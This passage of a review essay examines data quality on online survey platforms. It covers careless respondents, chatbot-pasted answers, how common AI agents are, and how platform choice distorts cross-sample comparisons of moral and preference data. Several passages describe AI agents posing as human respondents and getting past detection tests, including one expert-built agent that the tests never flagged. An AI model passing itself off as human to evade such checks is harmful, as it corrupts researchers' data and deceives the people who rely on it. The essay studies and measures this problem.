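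In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accuse Westwood of treating different risks as one. Giving an agent a survey link and having it fill in the answers shows that agents can answer surveys. Agents that join a platform on their own, pass its identity checks and keep up believable accounts for months would be a much larger threat, and Rothschild and colleagues say Westwood never tested whether that was possible. They also object that Westwood didn't release the agent's code, so other researchers can't check the results.

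One of the five researchers who wrote the reply works for Prolific, and another used to advise the company. *PNAS*, the journal that published Westwood's article, rejected the reply in May 2026. The distinction is still sound, because an agent's ability to finish a survey is very weak evidence of how many agents are on a platform.

Other claims about agents rest on indirect evidence. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) examined the reaction times of 39 people on Prolific. Several participants' reaction times looked more like simulated data than like normal human ones, which are usually skewed and depend partly on the previous trial. But the three suspicious signs didn't all appear in the same people, and in a group this size, some participants will seem odd on at least one sign by chance. A reply,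 *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, states in its subtitle that unusual reaction times don't imply bots.

### Two estimates of how common agents are

Two studies from 2026 measured AI agents across many platforms, and at first their results seem to conflict.

Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They looked for AI agents mainly by checking whether a program was operating the browser, and flagged 11% to 16% of responses on MTurk but no more than 1% on any other platform.

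Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) reported much higher figures in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave a survey with 12 AI tests to 893 people on seven platforms and to 211 people in person. They kept the five tests that people rarely failed but commercial agents often did, and counted anyone who failed at least one of these as possible AI. In person, 2.4% failed at least one. Online, the share ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk, which the team reached through CloudResearch, with Connect at 10.8% and Qualtrics at 19.6%. The preprint, often cited as Chen and colleagues, gave the same range in March 2026, so the fieldwork was done by then.

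The studies measured different things. A person who pastes in text from a chatbot isn't an agent, so a check for automated browsers should let that person through. One of the five tests looked for unusual typing and pasting, which could flag the same person. On MTurk, this test flagged 37% of respondents, and the other four added only 4 percentage points. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues acknowledge that people who look up answers or paste text could fail their tests.

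The table puts both studies next to Xu and Malkin's.

| Study | What it counted | Prolific | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin, July–August 2025 | Suspicious pasting or admitted AI use | 8% | 83.7% |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, by March 2026 | Failing any of five AI tests | 6% | 41% |
| Gordon and colleagues, published 2026 | Signs of an automated browser | At most 1% | 11–16% |

On both platforms, the measured rate of AI use falls as the definition gets closer to a fully automated agent. Xu and Malkin found no agents at all in mid-2025, although they flagged most of their MTurk sample. The surveys, dates and participants differed, so the rates can't be compared exactly, but they are consistent with many MTurk workers pasting in text and far fewer running programs that completed the entire survey.

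A research assistant ran the in-person session, so participants had little opportunity to paste from other windows or look things up. People at home may fail the tests more often even without using AI, so the normal failure rate online could be above the 2.4% found in person. Prolific's failure rate of 6% (12 of 200 people) was also not significantly different from the in-person rate (5 of 211).

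Gordon and colleagues' result depends on a tool that outsiders can't inspect. Prolific built the tool and paid for the study, two of the seven researchers work there, and a third used to advise the company. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood declined an invitation to take part and objected that outsiders couldn't verify the tool. Prolific has the same complaint about Westwood.

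Prolific also has money at stake. Phelim Bradley, its chief executive, used the study in an open letter about AI agents and noted that the company refunds researchers twice the cost of any response from a detected agent. The study found almost no agents on most of Prolific's competitors, which one would not expect if it had been designed to favor Prolific over them. But a finding that online research is safe helps the whole industry.

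In a trial, the tool identified all 125 surveys completed by agents and cleared all 124 completed by people. The true rate of missed agents could still be about 2.4% for the five kinds of agent in the trial, and the tool might miss other kinds more often. In a challenge that Zhang, Walatka and colleagues set, an independent expert with full knowledge of their tests built one agent that the tests never detected. It cost $6.23 per survey, while the survey paid only $1, so ordinary fraudsters had no financial reason to use it.

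Gordon and colleagues doubt that even the flagged MTurk responses came from modern AI. The responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, like those from the simple scripts that people have used to fill in surveys for decades. When the team had three chatbots take the survey, the chatbots scored higher than human participants on nearly every quality measure. The study also found that differences in the quality of people's answers between types of platform mattered several times more than agents or AI-assisted answers.

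### How far AI answers move a result

The mixture formula used earlier for careless answers also works for AI answers. Suppose 60% of people support an option and 95% of AI answers are in favor of it. If 1% of answers come from AI, observed support is 0.99 × 60% + 0.01 × 95%, or about 60.4%. If 16% come from AI, observed support is 0.84 × 60% + 0.16 × 95% = 65.6%.

The first error would be too small to notice in a survey of 1,000 people. The second is large enough to look like a real difference in values between two platforms, and recruiting more people wouldn't remove it.

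Smith (2026) found in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that AI respondents make some answers look nearly universal, so 95% is plausible. The direction in which automated responses would shift the result is less certain, because an AI model might favor the option that most people reject, and a script that clicks at random would pull the figure down towards 50%. If Gordon and colleagues are right about the flagged MTurk responses, the 65.6% doesn't describe MTurk very well.

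Sehgal and colleagues cite two other estimates. In one simulation, having 10% of participants use AI reduced an experiment's effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, the reduction expected if those participants didn't respond to the experiment at all. In another, 4.4% AI use raised a result by 2.3 percentage points. Both simulations used rates of AI use more than four times the rate Sehgal and colleagues found on Prolific.

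Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked respondents to judge how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Those who failed the AI tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. The average was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 in the in-person group. After excluding everyone who failed, the averages were 1.22 and 0.85, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

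Excluding suspected AI answers removed about three-quarters of an apparent difference in moral views between the two groups. But the question was about AI use itself, and people who paste in chatbot answers probably do think using AI is acceptable. Excluding them removes sincere opinions along with any AI agents. A question about lying or euthanasia would have been a better test.

### When answers start to sound alike

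In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that about a third of their participants admitted using language models for written answers. They also found that models' answers were less varied and more positive than people's.

Xu and Malkin found a similar pattern when they asked participants who they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 flagged participants, 16 named a scientist or technologist, including six who chose Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 did. The unflagged participants most often chose someone they knew, such as a friend or a relative who had died.

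Their survey also asked how drone operators should handle people's data. Flagged answers typically mentioned four themes and unflagged answers one, but the flagged answers expressed their themes in more similar ways. About 30% of unflagged answers asked operators to delete the data, one of the things people most wanted, compared with only 11% of flagged answers. Here too, the difference between platforms may explain part of the result.

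The same thing could happen to moral views. Pew's instructions for sorting replies include examples that look AI-written and examples that don't. One answer that Pew counts as relevant is just "put GOD back", while the AI-looking answers tend to express concern about living costs, healthcare and education in long, balanced sentences. If the person who wrote "put GOD back" had used a chatbot, it could easily have turned a strong religious demand into a measured paragraph about household budgets.

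Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) warn in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that models often reproduce the norms of rich Western countries, so chatbot use could make an international sample look less diverse than it is. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* cites earlier research in which several models leaned towards socially desirable traits when they inferred that they were being evaluated. A worker who submits a model's answer may therefore appear kinder or more conscientious than people who answered for themselves.

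Answers that workers take from AI tools may hide real disagreements between groups, whereas AI agents that pretend to be particular kinds of people could exaggerate those disagreements into stereotypes. Smith found that AI respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) also found that AI "digital twins" were especially inaccurate about Republicans and Black adults. If a sample contains both kinds of AI answers, the errors could partly cancel out, and the group differences might look normal.

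AI can still influence people who don't use it during a study. Rilla, Werner and colleagues cite evidence that spoken language has changed since ChatGPT's release. Survey checks can't remove this influence because it's already part of how the person talks.

### When models learn from their own preferences

If a worker lets a chatbot choose between two responses, the developer gets a model's opinion instead of the human opinion they paid for. The developer then trains the next language model on that choice, and workers can use the new model to answer the next round of comparisons.

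Workers can exaggerate majority preferences when they label data using AI models trained on earlier preference data. If 60% of people prefer comforting responses to blunt ones, a model trained to get high scores may be comforting almost always, because comforting responses are more likely to score well. When a worker asks the model which of two responses is better, it will probably pick the comforting one nearly every time too. The large minority who prefer blunt answers then have less influence on the next dataset than on the first.

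This distortion is limited as long as people supply most of the answers. In the example with 16% AI answers, observed support for the popular option can't rise above 66.4%, even if the model picks that option every time and the process repeats for years. The distortion would keep growing only if more workers used AI or if chatbots changed people's own preferences.

Circularity also makes it harder to evaluate models. Suppose a model's answers match people's on 70% of moral questions, but that model also produced 10% of the answers in the test set. If it answers consistently, it will match all of those, and its score will rise to 73% even though its answers are no closer to people's views.

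Researchers know that workers may submit AI-written answers, but they don't always remove them. Between August 2025 and March 2026, Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 58 had used them to evaluate models and 38 to train machine learning systems. Forty-four had noticed AI-written answers in their data, and six of those researchers had kept some of these answers without treating them differently. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

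Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, warns that even modest AI use can make extreme attitudes look milder and eventually feed back into training data. But Lin also asks when researchers should accept AI use as a normal part of how people answer. Someone who regularly discusses moral problems with a chatbot before deciding may give a more realistic answer with it than without it. That argument is reasonable if the goal is to describe how people make decisions today, but it is less convincing for data meant to train the next model, because developers can get a chatbot's answers themselves for much less than they pay a worker.

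## What happens when the same moral and preference questions go to different platforms

If recruitment, carelessness, pay and AI tools all affect answers, the same questions should get different answers on different platforms. Few researchers have tested this with moral questions, and even fewer have tried to measure how much of the difference comes from who took part. The most thorough attempt is a survey about AI.

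### One survey, two samples of Americans

Sentience Institute, a nonprofit think tank, regularly asks Americans what they think of AI and whether AI systems deserve moral consideration. It usually recruits through a group of market-research panels that includes Ipsos, Dynata and Disqo. In November and December 2024, it also ran the survey on Prolific. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares 1,099 adults from the Ipsos-led panels with 1,510 from Prolific's "Representative Sample" option.

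The Ipsos-led and Prolific samples gave significantly different answers to 82% of the items. In the Ipsos-led sample, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI (AI that can have experiences), compared with 57% on Prolific. People on Prolific also expressed less moral concern for AI and saw less risk in it.

The 82% is less dramatic than it sounds, because in samples this large a difference of about four percentage points is statistically significant. But the difference on the ban is nine points, which is large enough to reverse a trend. Support in the institute's usual panels was 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023. If the institute had switched to Prolific in 2024, support would have appeared to fall by five points instead of rising by four.

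Different weighting may explain some of the difference on individual items. Pauketat and colleagues weighted the Ipsos-led sample to match the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income, but weighted the Prolific sample only on age, sex and race or ethnicity. Before weighting, 51% of the Prolific sample had a degree, compared with 39% of the Ipsos-led sample. Prolific participants were also more liberal and less religious, and 36% said they were atheist, agnostic or had no religion, compared with 22% of Ipsos-led participants.

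The samples differed even more in their experience of AI. On Prolific, 64% had had a conversation with an AI or robot, compared with 29% in the Ipsos-led sample. In the Ipsos-led sample, 48% reported none of the AI experiences on the survey's list, compared with 16% on Prolific.

### How much the measured traits explain

Pauketat and colleagues used an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition to find out whether such traits accounted for the different attitudes. This method, which economists developed to study wage gaps, divides the difference between two groups' averages into a part explained by their measured traits and an unexplained part.

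The analyst starts by fitting a separate line to each sample. With a single trait, the line gives:

average answer = a + b × average trait

Here b is how much the answer changes when the trait goes up by one unit, and a is the predicted answer when the trait is zero. Let x be the average trait, and let I and P stand for the Ipsos-led and Prolific samples. In the version Pauketat and colleagues used, which treats the two samples equally, the difference is:

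gap = (x_I − x_P) × (b_I + b_P)/2 + (a_I − a_P) + (b_I − b_P) × (x_I + x_P)/2

The explained part is the difference in the trait between the two samples, multiplied by the average slope. The rest is unexplained, because it comes from people with the same trait value answering differently in the two samples. With several traits, each one adds its own terms.

On the survey's index of moral concern for AI, the Ipsos-led sample averaged 2.94 and the Prolific sample 2.51, a gap of 0.43 points. The measured traits explained 4.3% of the gap, or about 0.02 points.

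People in the Ipsos-led sample averaged 1.43 on a question about how often they read or watched material about AI, while people on Prolific averaged 1.90. People with more exposure to AI tended to have more moral concern, so on this trait alone the Prolific sample should have scored higher. Exposure therefore contributed −9.1% of the gap, or −0.039 points. If the decomposition measured exposure with this question alone, the average slope between exposure and moral concern must have been about 0.083, because (1.43 − 1.90) × 0.083 = −0.039.

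When many traits predict a gap in the opposite direction, the total explained share becomes negative. For example, suppose a shop in a rich neighborhood sells a smaller amount of expensive cheese than one in a poor neighborhood. Accounting for customers' incomes makes the difference harder to explain, because the richer customers should have bought more. Four of the six indices had negative explained shares.

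| Index | Ipsos-led | Prolific | Gap | Share explained | Gap left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing minds in AI | 45.61 | 40.62 | 4.99 | −44.4% | 7.20 |
| Moral concern for AI | 2.94 | 2.51 | 0.43 | 4.3% | 0.41 |
| Good treatment of sentient AI | 3.98 | 3.79 | 0.19 | −120.1% | 0.42 |
| Caution about sentient AI | 4.82 | 4.51 | 0.31 | 7.6% | 0.29 |
| Activism for sentient AI | 3.81 | 3.58 | 0.23 | −110.6% | 0.48 |
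| Perceived threat from AI | 4.72 | 4.47 | 0.25 | −40.1% | 0.35 |

Based on the measured traits, the Prolific sample should have scored 0.23 points higher on the treatment index than the Ipsos-led sample. It actually scored 0.19 points lower, which leaves an unexplained gap of 0.42 points. Adjusting the Prolific sample to match the Ipsos-led sample's traits would therefore widen the gap between them. The percentage is so large mainly because the original gap was small.

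The income data also look suspicious. Only 6% of the Prolific sample reported an income of $100,000 or more, compared with well over a third of the Ipsos-led sample. The difference is so large that some people may have reported their own income and others their household's. Income accounts for −31.3% of the gap on treatment and −38% on activism, so such a misunderstanding would noticeably change the results.

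### Which sample is wrong?

Pauketat and colleagues treat the Ipsos-led sample as more representative and suggest that traits they didn't measure may explain the rest of the gap. This is plausible, since people who join Prolific may differ in their interest in technology or their trust in companies. But the Ipsos-led panels are also opt-in, and matching the census on six traits doesn't ensure that their members hold typical views or read the questions.

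In the nine-sample comparison, market-research panels matched the public better than Prolific did, but their respondents answered more carelessly. Respondents from Dynata, one of the panels in the Ipsos-led group, were also among the least attentive in Peer and colleagues' 2020 test. An Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition can't separate the effects of unmeasured traits from those of inattention, because both end up in the unexplained part.

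The Ipsos-led sample scored higher on all six indices. Its members were more concerned for AI, more afraid of it, and more supportive of both activism for sentient AI and caution about creating it. Someone can consistently believe that sentient AI would deserve protection and that nobody should build it. But the same pattern would also appear if some respondents agreed with whatever they read.

If true support for the ban is 57% and careless people always agree, the mixture formula implies that about 21% of the Ipsos-led sample would have to be careless to produce 66% support (0.79 × 57% + 0.21 × 100% = 66%). If careless people agreed only 80% of the time, the figure would be 39%. Careless people who clicked at random would pull support down towards 50%, so they can't explain the gap.

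A figure of 21% is possible, given that nearly a third of Prime Panels' members failed a simple vocabulary screening. But it holds only if careless people agree every time, so inattention more likely explains some of the gap than all of it. Pauketat and colleagues don't compare how attentive the two samples were, but they have released the data. If the Ipsos-led sample also agreed more with statements that express less concern for AI, a habit of agreeing would be the likely cause.

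### Praise for a bank robber

There is direct evidence of such a habit on MTurk. Cova and Martinez (2024), in *Failure to Comprehend Determinism or Failure to Measure Comprehension?*, put the same questions to Americans on MTurk and Prolific at the same time. Participants read about "Universe A", where earlier events completely cause everything that happens. Some then read about Jeremy, who lives there and robs a bank, and rated how far they agreed with several statements about him. The 146 MTurk workers and 120 Prolific participants who got this version had all passed two bot checks and an easy comprehension question. The MTurk workers also had at least 500 completed tasks and a 97% approval rate.

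| Answer | MTurk | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy deserves blame | 88.4% | 64.2% |
| Jeremy deserves praise | 55.5% | 2.5% |
| Jeremy acted of his own free will | 78.1% | 48.3% |
| Correctly agreed that Jeremy lives in Universe A | 82.2% | 91.7% |
| Failed to reject the claim that Jeremy lives in Universe B | 58.2% | 9.2% |

At least 43% of the MTurk workers said that Jeremy deserved both blame and praise for the robbery. This makes it hard to believe that their answers about blame reflect a real moral disagreement about whether people can be responsible for actions they were bound to take. Philosophers have argued about that question for centuries, so the answers about blame would look like a real disagreement if taken alone.

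Cova and Martinez think many MTurk workers answered at random but favored the right-hand side of the scale, where the "agree" options were. These workers would look sensible only when the right answer was to agree.

Earlier MTurk studies had concluded that most people can't grasp a universe without chance, because they keep assuming that someone in it could have acted differently. But in the bank robbery version, 73% of people on Prolific passed a test for this mistake, compared with 19% on MTurk. Most people on both platforms also made a different mistake, thinking that Jeremy would have robbed the bank whatever he had tried to do.

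### Fairness judgments from two merged platforms

Platform differences are harder to notice when researchers combine the samples. *Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) studied the preferences that developers use to train content filters. The study collected judgments on 1,500 pairs of online comments that were nearly identical but mentioned different groups. One pair differed in whether the writer asked how many Muslims or how many Lutherans lived in a town.

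Lerner and colleagues deliberately chose pairs of comments that had divided earlier annotators. For each pair, annotators could say that deleting one comment and keeping the other would be unfair, that deleting the first was more justifiable, that deleting the second was more justifiable, or that deleting either one alone was fine. The researchers mostly combined the last three answers into one category, which amounts to allowing unequal treatment.

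The researchers presented their plans to an ethics committee in May 2023, then recruited 500 people from each platform. Each person judged 20 pairs for $2.40. MTurk workers needed at least 5,000 completed tasks and a 95% approval rate, while people on Prolific needed at least 1,000 tasks and a 97% approval rate. Requiring 5,000 tasks on Prolific would have left only a little over 300 people to recruit from.

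Of the first 500 MTurk submissions, only 140 were usable. The survey's 12-minute time limit probably wasn't the main problem. Some workers complained about it, and the median time on Prolific was 13 minutes, but quality was similarly poor in a later MTurk batch without the limit. Between those two batches, Lerner and colleagues tried admitting only workers who answered two test questions correctly. This raised the share of usable submissions from 28% to 65%, but the next 203 submissions took about three weeks, compared with four hours for the first 500. The team then dropped the test.

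The final samples differed in several ways:

| Annotators | MTurk | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 53.8% | 52.6% |
| Republicans | 24.8% | 16.2% |
| Independents | 21.4% | 31.2% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 66.6% | 54.6% |
| LGBTQ+ | 14.8% | 20.6% |

In the main text, Lerner and colleagues call the two samples' demographics "very similar" and give this as a reason for merging them, but in an appendix they call the distributions of age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity "quite different". The appendix is more accurate, at least for education and party. With 500 people on each platform, chance would very rarely produce a 12-point difference in the share of graduates.

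They also merged the samples because annotators disagreed with one another to a similar extent on both platforms. This doesn't show that annotators on the two platforms had the same preferences. If 70% of people on one platform consider a deletion unfair and 30% do on the other, the amount of disagreement is the same, but the majorities hold opposite views.

In the merged data, the odds of allowing unequal treatment (the share who allow it divided by the share who don't) were 0.79 times as high for people with only a high school education as for graduates. The regression included gender, race, age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity, but not the platform. Since MTurk supplied more of the graduates, anything that made MTurk workers answer differently could look like an effect of education.

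The different shares of graduates on the two platforms can't distort the merged odds ratio much by themselves. If education made no difference, but 50% of people on MTurk allowed unequal treatment compared with 40% on Prolific, then 45.5% of graduates in the merged sample would allow it, as would 44.3% of people with a high school education. That gives an odds ratio of 0.95. To produce a ratio of 0.79 this way, the platforms would have to differ by nearly 50 percentage points.

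Careless workers who lie about their education could distort the odds ratio far more. Suppose that 40% of careful people on both platforms allow unequal treatment, regardless of education, and that 100 of the 500 MTurk workers click at random and claim to have a degree. Three of the four options allow unequal treatment, so 75% of the random answers do too. The random clickers are among the 606 people in the merged sample who report a degree, and they raise this group's rate from 40% to about 46%. The odds ratio is then (0.40/0.60) ÷ (0.458/0.542) = 0.79, the same as the published figure, even though education has no effect.

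Lerner and colleagues inspected suspicious submissions by hand, so 100 random clickers may well be an overestimate. The calculation shows only that the education effect could come from the platform. Adding the platform to the regression wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the false link between education and fairness would also exist within the MTurk sample. It would be better to estimate the effect on each platform separately and see whether it appears on both.

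### Dilemmas, God and abortion

Participants' familiarity with a question can also make answers differ between platforms. On the trolley problem, *Online panels in social science research* found that 78% of MTurk workers would turn the trolley, compared with 89% of Prime Panels members who had passed the screening. Nearly equal shares of the two samples would push the bystander (30.5% and 31.4%, respectively).

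About 61% of the MTurk workers had seen the trolley problem before, compared with 11% of the screened Prime Panels members. Among the MTurk newcomers to the problem, 85.5% would turn the trolley and 34.4% would push the bystander. The difference between the two versions was 58 percentage points on Prime Panels, 48 on MTurk as a whole and 51 among the MTurk newcomers, so familiarity seems to explain about a third of the platform difference. The researchers concluded that familiarity accounted for the platform difference, which was no longer statistically significant when only the newcomers were counted on MTurk. But there were only 173 newcomers, so even a real difference could easily have failed to reach significance.

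People who failed the Prime Panels screening gave fairly similar answers to everyone else, with 80% saying they would turn the trolley and 38% saying they would push. On MTurk, Hauser and colleagues had found that 64% of blocked workers would push. The effect of poor attention on moral judgments evidently differs between pools.

In another experiment, people gave their own view of abortion and God's view, in random order. Among screened Prime Panels members, thinking about God's view first increased opposition to abortion by 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, which was only just significant. On MTurk, the increase was 0.06 points. About 80% of the screened Prime Panels members believed in God, compared with 58.5% of the MTurk workers, and asking for God's view probably has little effect on people who don't believe in God. The difference between the platforms therefore looks like an enrolment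 effect, which more careful answers on MTurk wouldn't have removed.

### Rankings that survive a change of platform

Agreement is much higher in some comparisons. In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked 1,270 MTurk workers about 11 possible rights for AI and robots, such as owning property or being protected from cruelty. They repeated the survey with 164 people from a Qualtrics panel who matched the US population on gender, age and region. The two samples ranked the rights in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.86. The correlation was 0.66 after participants read short texts meant to change their minds.

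Lima and colleagues concluded that MTurk workers' views were similar to the general public's, but they didn't compare the exact levels of support because the survey looked different on the Qualtrics panel. Two samples can rank 11 rights identically even if one is much more favorable to every right. Similarly, in the Sentience Institute's survey, leaving aside moral concern and seeing minds in AI, both samples scored highest on caution, followed by threat, treatment and activism, although every average was lower on Prolific.

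*A Political Spectrograph* (2025) also found mixed results when it compared political ratings from Prolific participants with those from an earlier pilot group of volunteers and MTurk "Masters". Nearly all of the main effects appeared in both samples. One exception was that strong Republicans on Prolific seemed swayed by who had made a statement. In the pilot group, these differences were absent or, in several cases, reversed. The study suggests that Prolific participants may be less used to such experiments, but differences between volunteers and paid workers could also explain the result.

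Two samples can also have similar averages even when one is much noisier. *The Experimenters' Dilemma* (2021) compared economic games in a laboratory, on MTurk and on Prolific. It cites earlier research in which people cooperated about as often on MTurk as in laboratories. In its own data, Prolific was about as noisy as the laboratory, but samples from both online platforms had little power to detect effects.

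### Judging voices and videos

Ratings of sound and picture quality are a useful contrast because researchers know which recordings are artificial or damaged. In *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023) had people rate how natural three text-to-speech systems and recordings of a human speaker sounded, on a scale from 1 to 5. American MTurk workers gave the systems 3.73, 3.73 and 3.79 and the human 3.87. The differences between the systems weren't significant. Americans on Prolific gave the same systems 2.81, 3.02 and 3.12, and the human 4.12. Students in Taiwan ranked the systems in the same order as the Prolific listeners.

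Only nine people on Prolific took part, compared with 90 on MTurk, so the Prolific ranking isn't very reliable. In another test with the same wording, a different Prolific group reversed the top two systems. Still, both Prolific groups rated the human well above every system, while the MTurk workers rated them almost the same.

Chiang and colleagues then gave 90 MTurk workers ten pairs of recordings, each with one human and one artificial voice, and asked which sounded more natural. Only 29 workers chose the human voice more than 70% of the time. When these 29 rated the systems, all the differences between the systems were significant, and the system that MTurk workers with good approval records had rated lowest came second.

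In *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms*, Naderi and Cutler (2025) found close agreement between platforms after vetting. They asked people to compare damaged video clips with the originals. Over six months, 68% of 1,834 supposedly American MTurk workers used a remote desktop at least once, compared with 3% of 3,180 Prolific participants in a similar check. A remote desktop lets someone operate a computer in another place, which can make a worker abroad appear to be in the United States and also degrades the video.

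Some workers also seemed to pass the control questions without judging the picture. Of 26 workers with suspicious records, 15 passed three versions of the questions but failed when Naderi and Cutler changed the files so that file size no longer revealed the answer.

After Naderi and Cutler limited MTurk to vetted workers who didn't use remote desktops, ratings of individual clips on MTurk and Prolific had a correlation of 0.94. The main exception was video that froze, which people on Prolific rated more harshly. A few undetected remote-desktop users on MTurk could explain the difference, since such users had failed to notice even severe freezing, but Naderi and Cutler don't settle on a cause.

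In both studies, researchers could select good raters because they knew which voice was human or which clip they had damaged. They have no such test for answers to a moral dilemma, though they can check whether people understood it. If they select people for giving the "right" verdict, they decide the result in advance.

### Which questions seem most sensitive

MTurk and Prolific differed most on praise for the bank robber, a question where nearly every careful person disagreed. The gap was 53 points, compared with 24 points for blame. Questions about extreme or unusual moral views are therefore especially risky in a sample where many people agree by habit. A preference dataset is less exposed to this problem if workers choose between two responses shown in random order, because they can't agree with both.

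The choice of platform also seems to affect levels of support more than it affects rankings or large differences between two versions of a question. Every sample was much more willing to turn the trolley than to push the bystander, but the exact percentages varied. Platform choice may particularly affect answers about unfamiliar subjects such as sentient AI, because many people have no settled opinion on them, though the evidence for this comes mostly from one survey.

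The evidence is thin, and much of it is out of date. All of these comparisons of moral and political views except the Sentience Institute's involve MTurk, which is now closed. None of them gave workers on several platforms the same pairs of chatbot responses to choose between, which is what developers of preference datasets would most need. *Can we trust online crowdworkers?* (2020) comes closer than most. It compared preferences for computer-generated characters among people in a laboratory, on Prolific and on MTurk, but each group had only 24 people. With groups that small, the difference wouldn't be statistically significant even if 12 people in one group and 18 in another preferred a character.

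## How platform differences pass for differences in values

Suppose 69% of a sample from one country approves of a policy, compared with 64% of a sample from another. The gap can have three parts:

observed difference = population difference + enrolment effect + response effect

Researchers usually want the population difference. The other two parts depend on how much each platform shifts its own result. If both platforms attract people who are four points more favorable than their countries' populations, the shifts cancel and the enrolment effect is zero.

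Now suppose true support is 70% in both countries, but 5% of answers on the first country's platform are careless, compared with 30% on the second's. If careless workers pick yes or no at random, measured support is 0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 50% = 69% in the first sample and 0.70 × 70% + 0.30 × 50% = 64% in the second. The five-point gap comes entirely from the platforms' different rates of careless answers.

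A significance test won't show that the gap is false. With 5,000 people in each sample, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a chance error) is about 0.94 points, so the false gap is 5.3 standard errors. With 500 people in each, it would be only 1.7 standard errors, and most researchers would dismiss it. With 50,000, it would be nearly 17. Larger samples measure the difference more precisely but don't show what causes it, so they make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

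Carelessness isn't the only explanation that fits. Each row below describes the second country differently, and each produces the same 64%.

| What is different about the second sample | True support in the country | True support among people who enrol | Careless answers | Recorded support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More careless answers | 70% | 70% | 30% | 64% |
| The country's opinions | 64.7% | 64.7% | 5% | 64% |
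| Who joins the platform | 70% | 64.7% | 5% | 64% |

The percentages can't show which row is more likely to be correct, because the country and the platform always change together. A third country on a third platform would add one more percentage to explain but three more unknowns.

### Countries with different suppliers

Researchers often have to recruit from a different source in each country. *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025), a comparison of American and Japanese preferences, recruited Americans through Prolific and Japanese participants through a service called Lancers, because Prolific had only 304 participants in Japan. *AfriHate* (2025) trained native speakers because it couldn't get annotators for African languages on MTurk or Prolific. In *CARE* (2025), a dataset of cultural preferences, five of the Japanese annotators were workers who had lived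 abroad, while all the other annotators were international students. A difference between Japanese and Arabic speakers in that dataset could partly be a difference between workers and students.

CREHate, a dataset of hate speech judgments, has unusually good recruitment records. To build it, Lee, Jung and colleagues had people in five countries label 1,580 English posts as hateful or not (*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, 2023). Five people from each country judged each post, and the majority decided that country's label. The team chose platforms based on where it could find annotators.

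| Country | Platform | Annotators in their twenties | "I don't know" answers | Agreement among annotators (1 = perfect) | GPT-4's match with the country's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Prolific | 52% | 6.3% | 0.41 | 78.0% |
| Britain | Prolific | 28% | 6.8% | 0.43 | 79.7% |
| South Africa | Prolific | 73% | 5.8% | 0.35 | 78.0% |
| United States | MTurk, "Masters" only | 3% | 2.7% | 0.46 | 80.6% |
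| Singapore | Tictag | 60% | 6.3% | 0.34 | 74.7% |

All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Australia and Britain agreed with each other most often (83.7%), and Singapore and South Africa least often (74.0%). Lee and colleagues also repeatedly drew random groups from all the annotators. Two such groups agreed on about 81% of posts, and the figure for Singapore and South Africa was more than eight standard deviations below that, which rules out chance. But the random groups mixed platforms as well as countries, so a platform effect could produce the same result.

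Lee and colleagues also found that annotators from different countries agreed less when their countries were further apart on an index of cultural distance, with a correlation of −0.66. On that index, the four country pairs that include Singapore score between 2.2 and 3.8, and the other six score below 0.5. The correlation therefore mostly compares Singapore with the other four countries, and Singapore was the only country where the study used Tictag.

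The South African results are better evidence of a real difference. The South African, British and Australian annotators all came from Prolific, yet the British and the Australians each agreed more with the American MTurk workers than with the South Africans. If the platform mattered most, they would have agreed more with the South Africans. The South Africans were much younger than the British, but Lee and colleagues found no significant differences between age groups.

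The annotators in South Africa, Britain and Australia all came from Prolific, so a difference in platform can't explain why South Africa differs from the other two, though different kinds of people may have joined Prolific in each country. The choice of platform may have affected Singapore's results, and the data can't rule this out. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that using a single platform for each country may have biased the labels.

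### Two waves of one dataset

The same problem arises when a researcher compares surveys from two different years on the same platform. If careless answers rise from 5% to 30% between surveys, measured support in the earlier example falls from 69% to 64% even though nobody has changed their mind.

Recruitment for Community Alignment changed within months. Zhang and colleagues collected the first wave of comparisons between April 10 and May 5, 2025, and the second between September 19 and October 7. The first wave hadn't matched their demographic targets, so they aimed the second at the groups it had missed. This improved the combined dataset but made comparing the waves a poor way to measure changes in opinion. Suppose 30% of people under 55 and 60% of older people prefer a traditional response. If the share of older people rises from 5% to 20%, overall support rises from 31.5% to 36% even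 if nobody changes their mind.

According to the records, recruitment changed between the waves, which may have distorted any trend by an unknown amount. The same language model wrote the candidate responses in both waves, so a change of model could not have contributed to the trend.

### Groups on merged platforms

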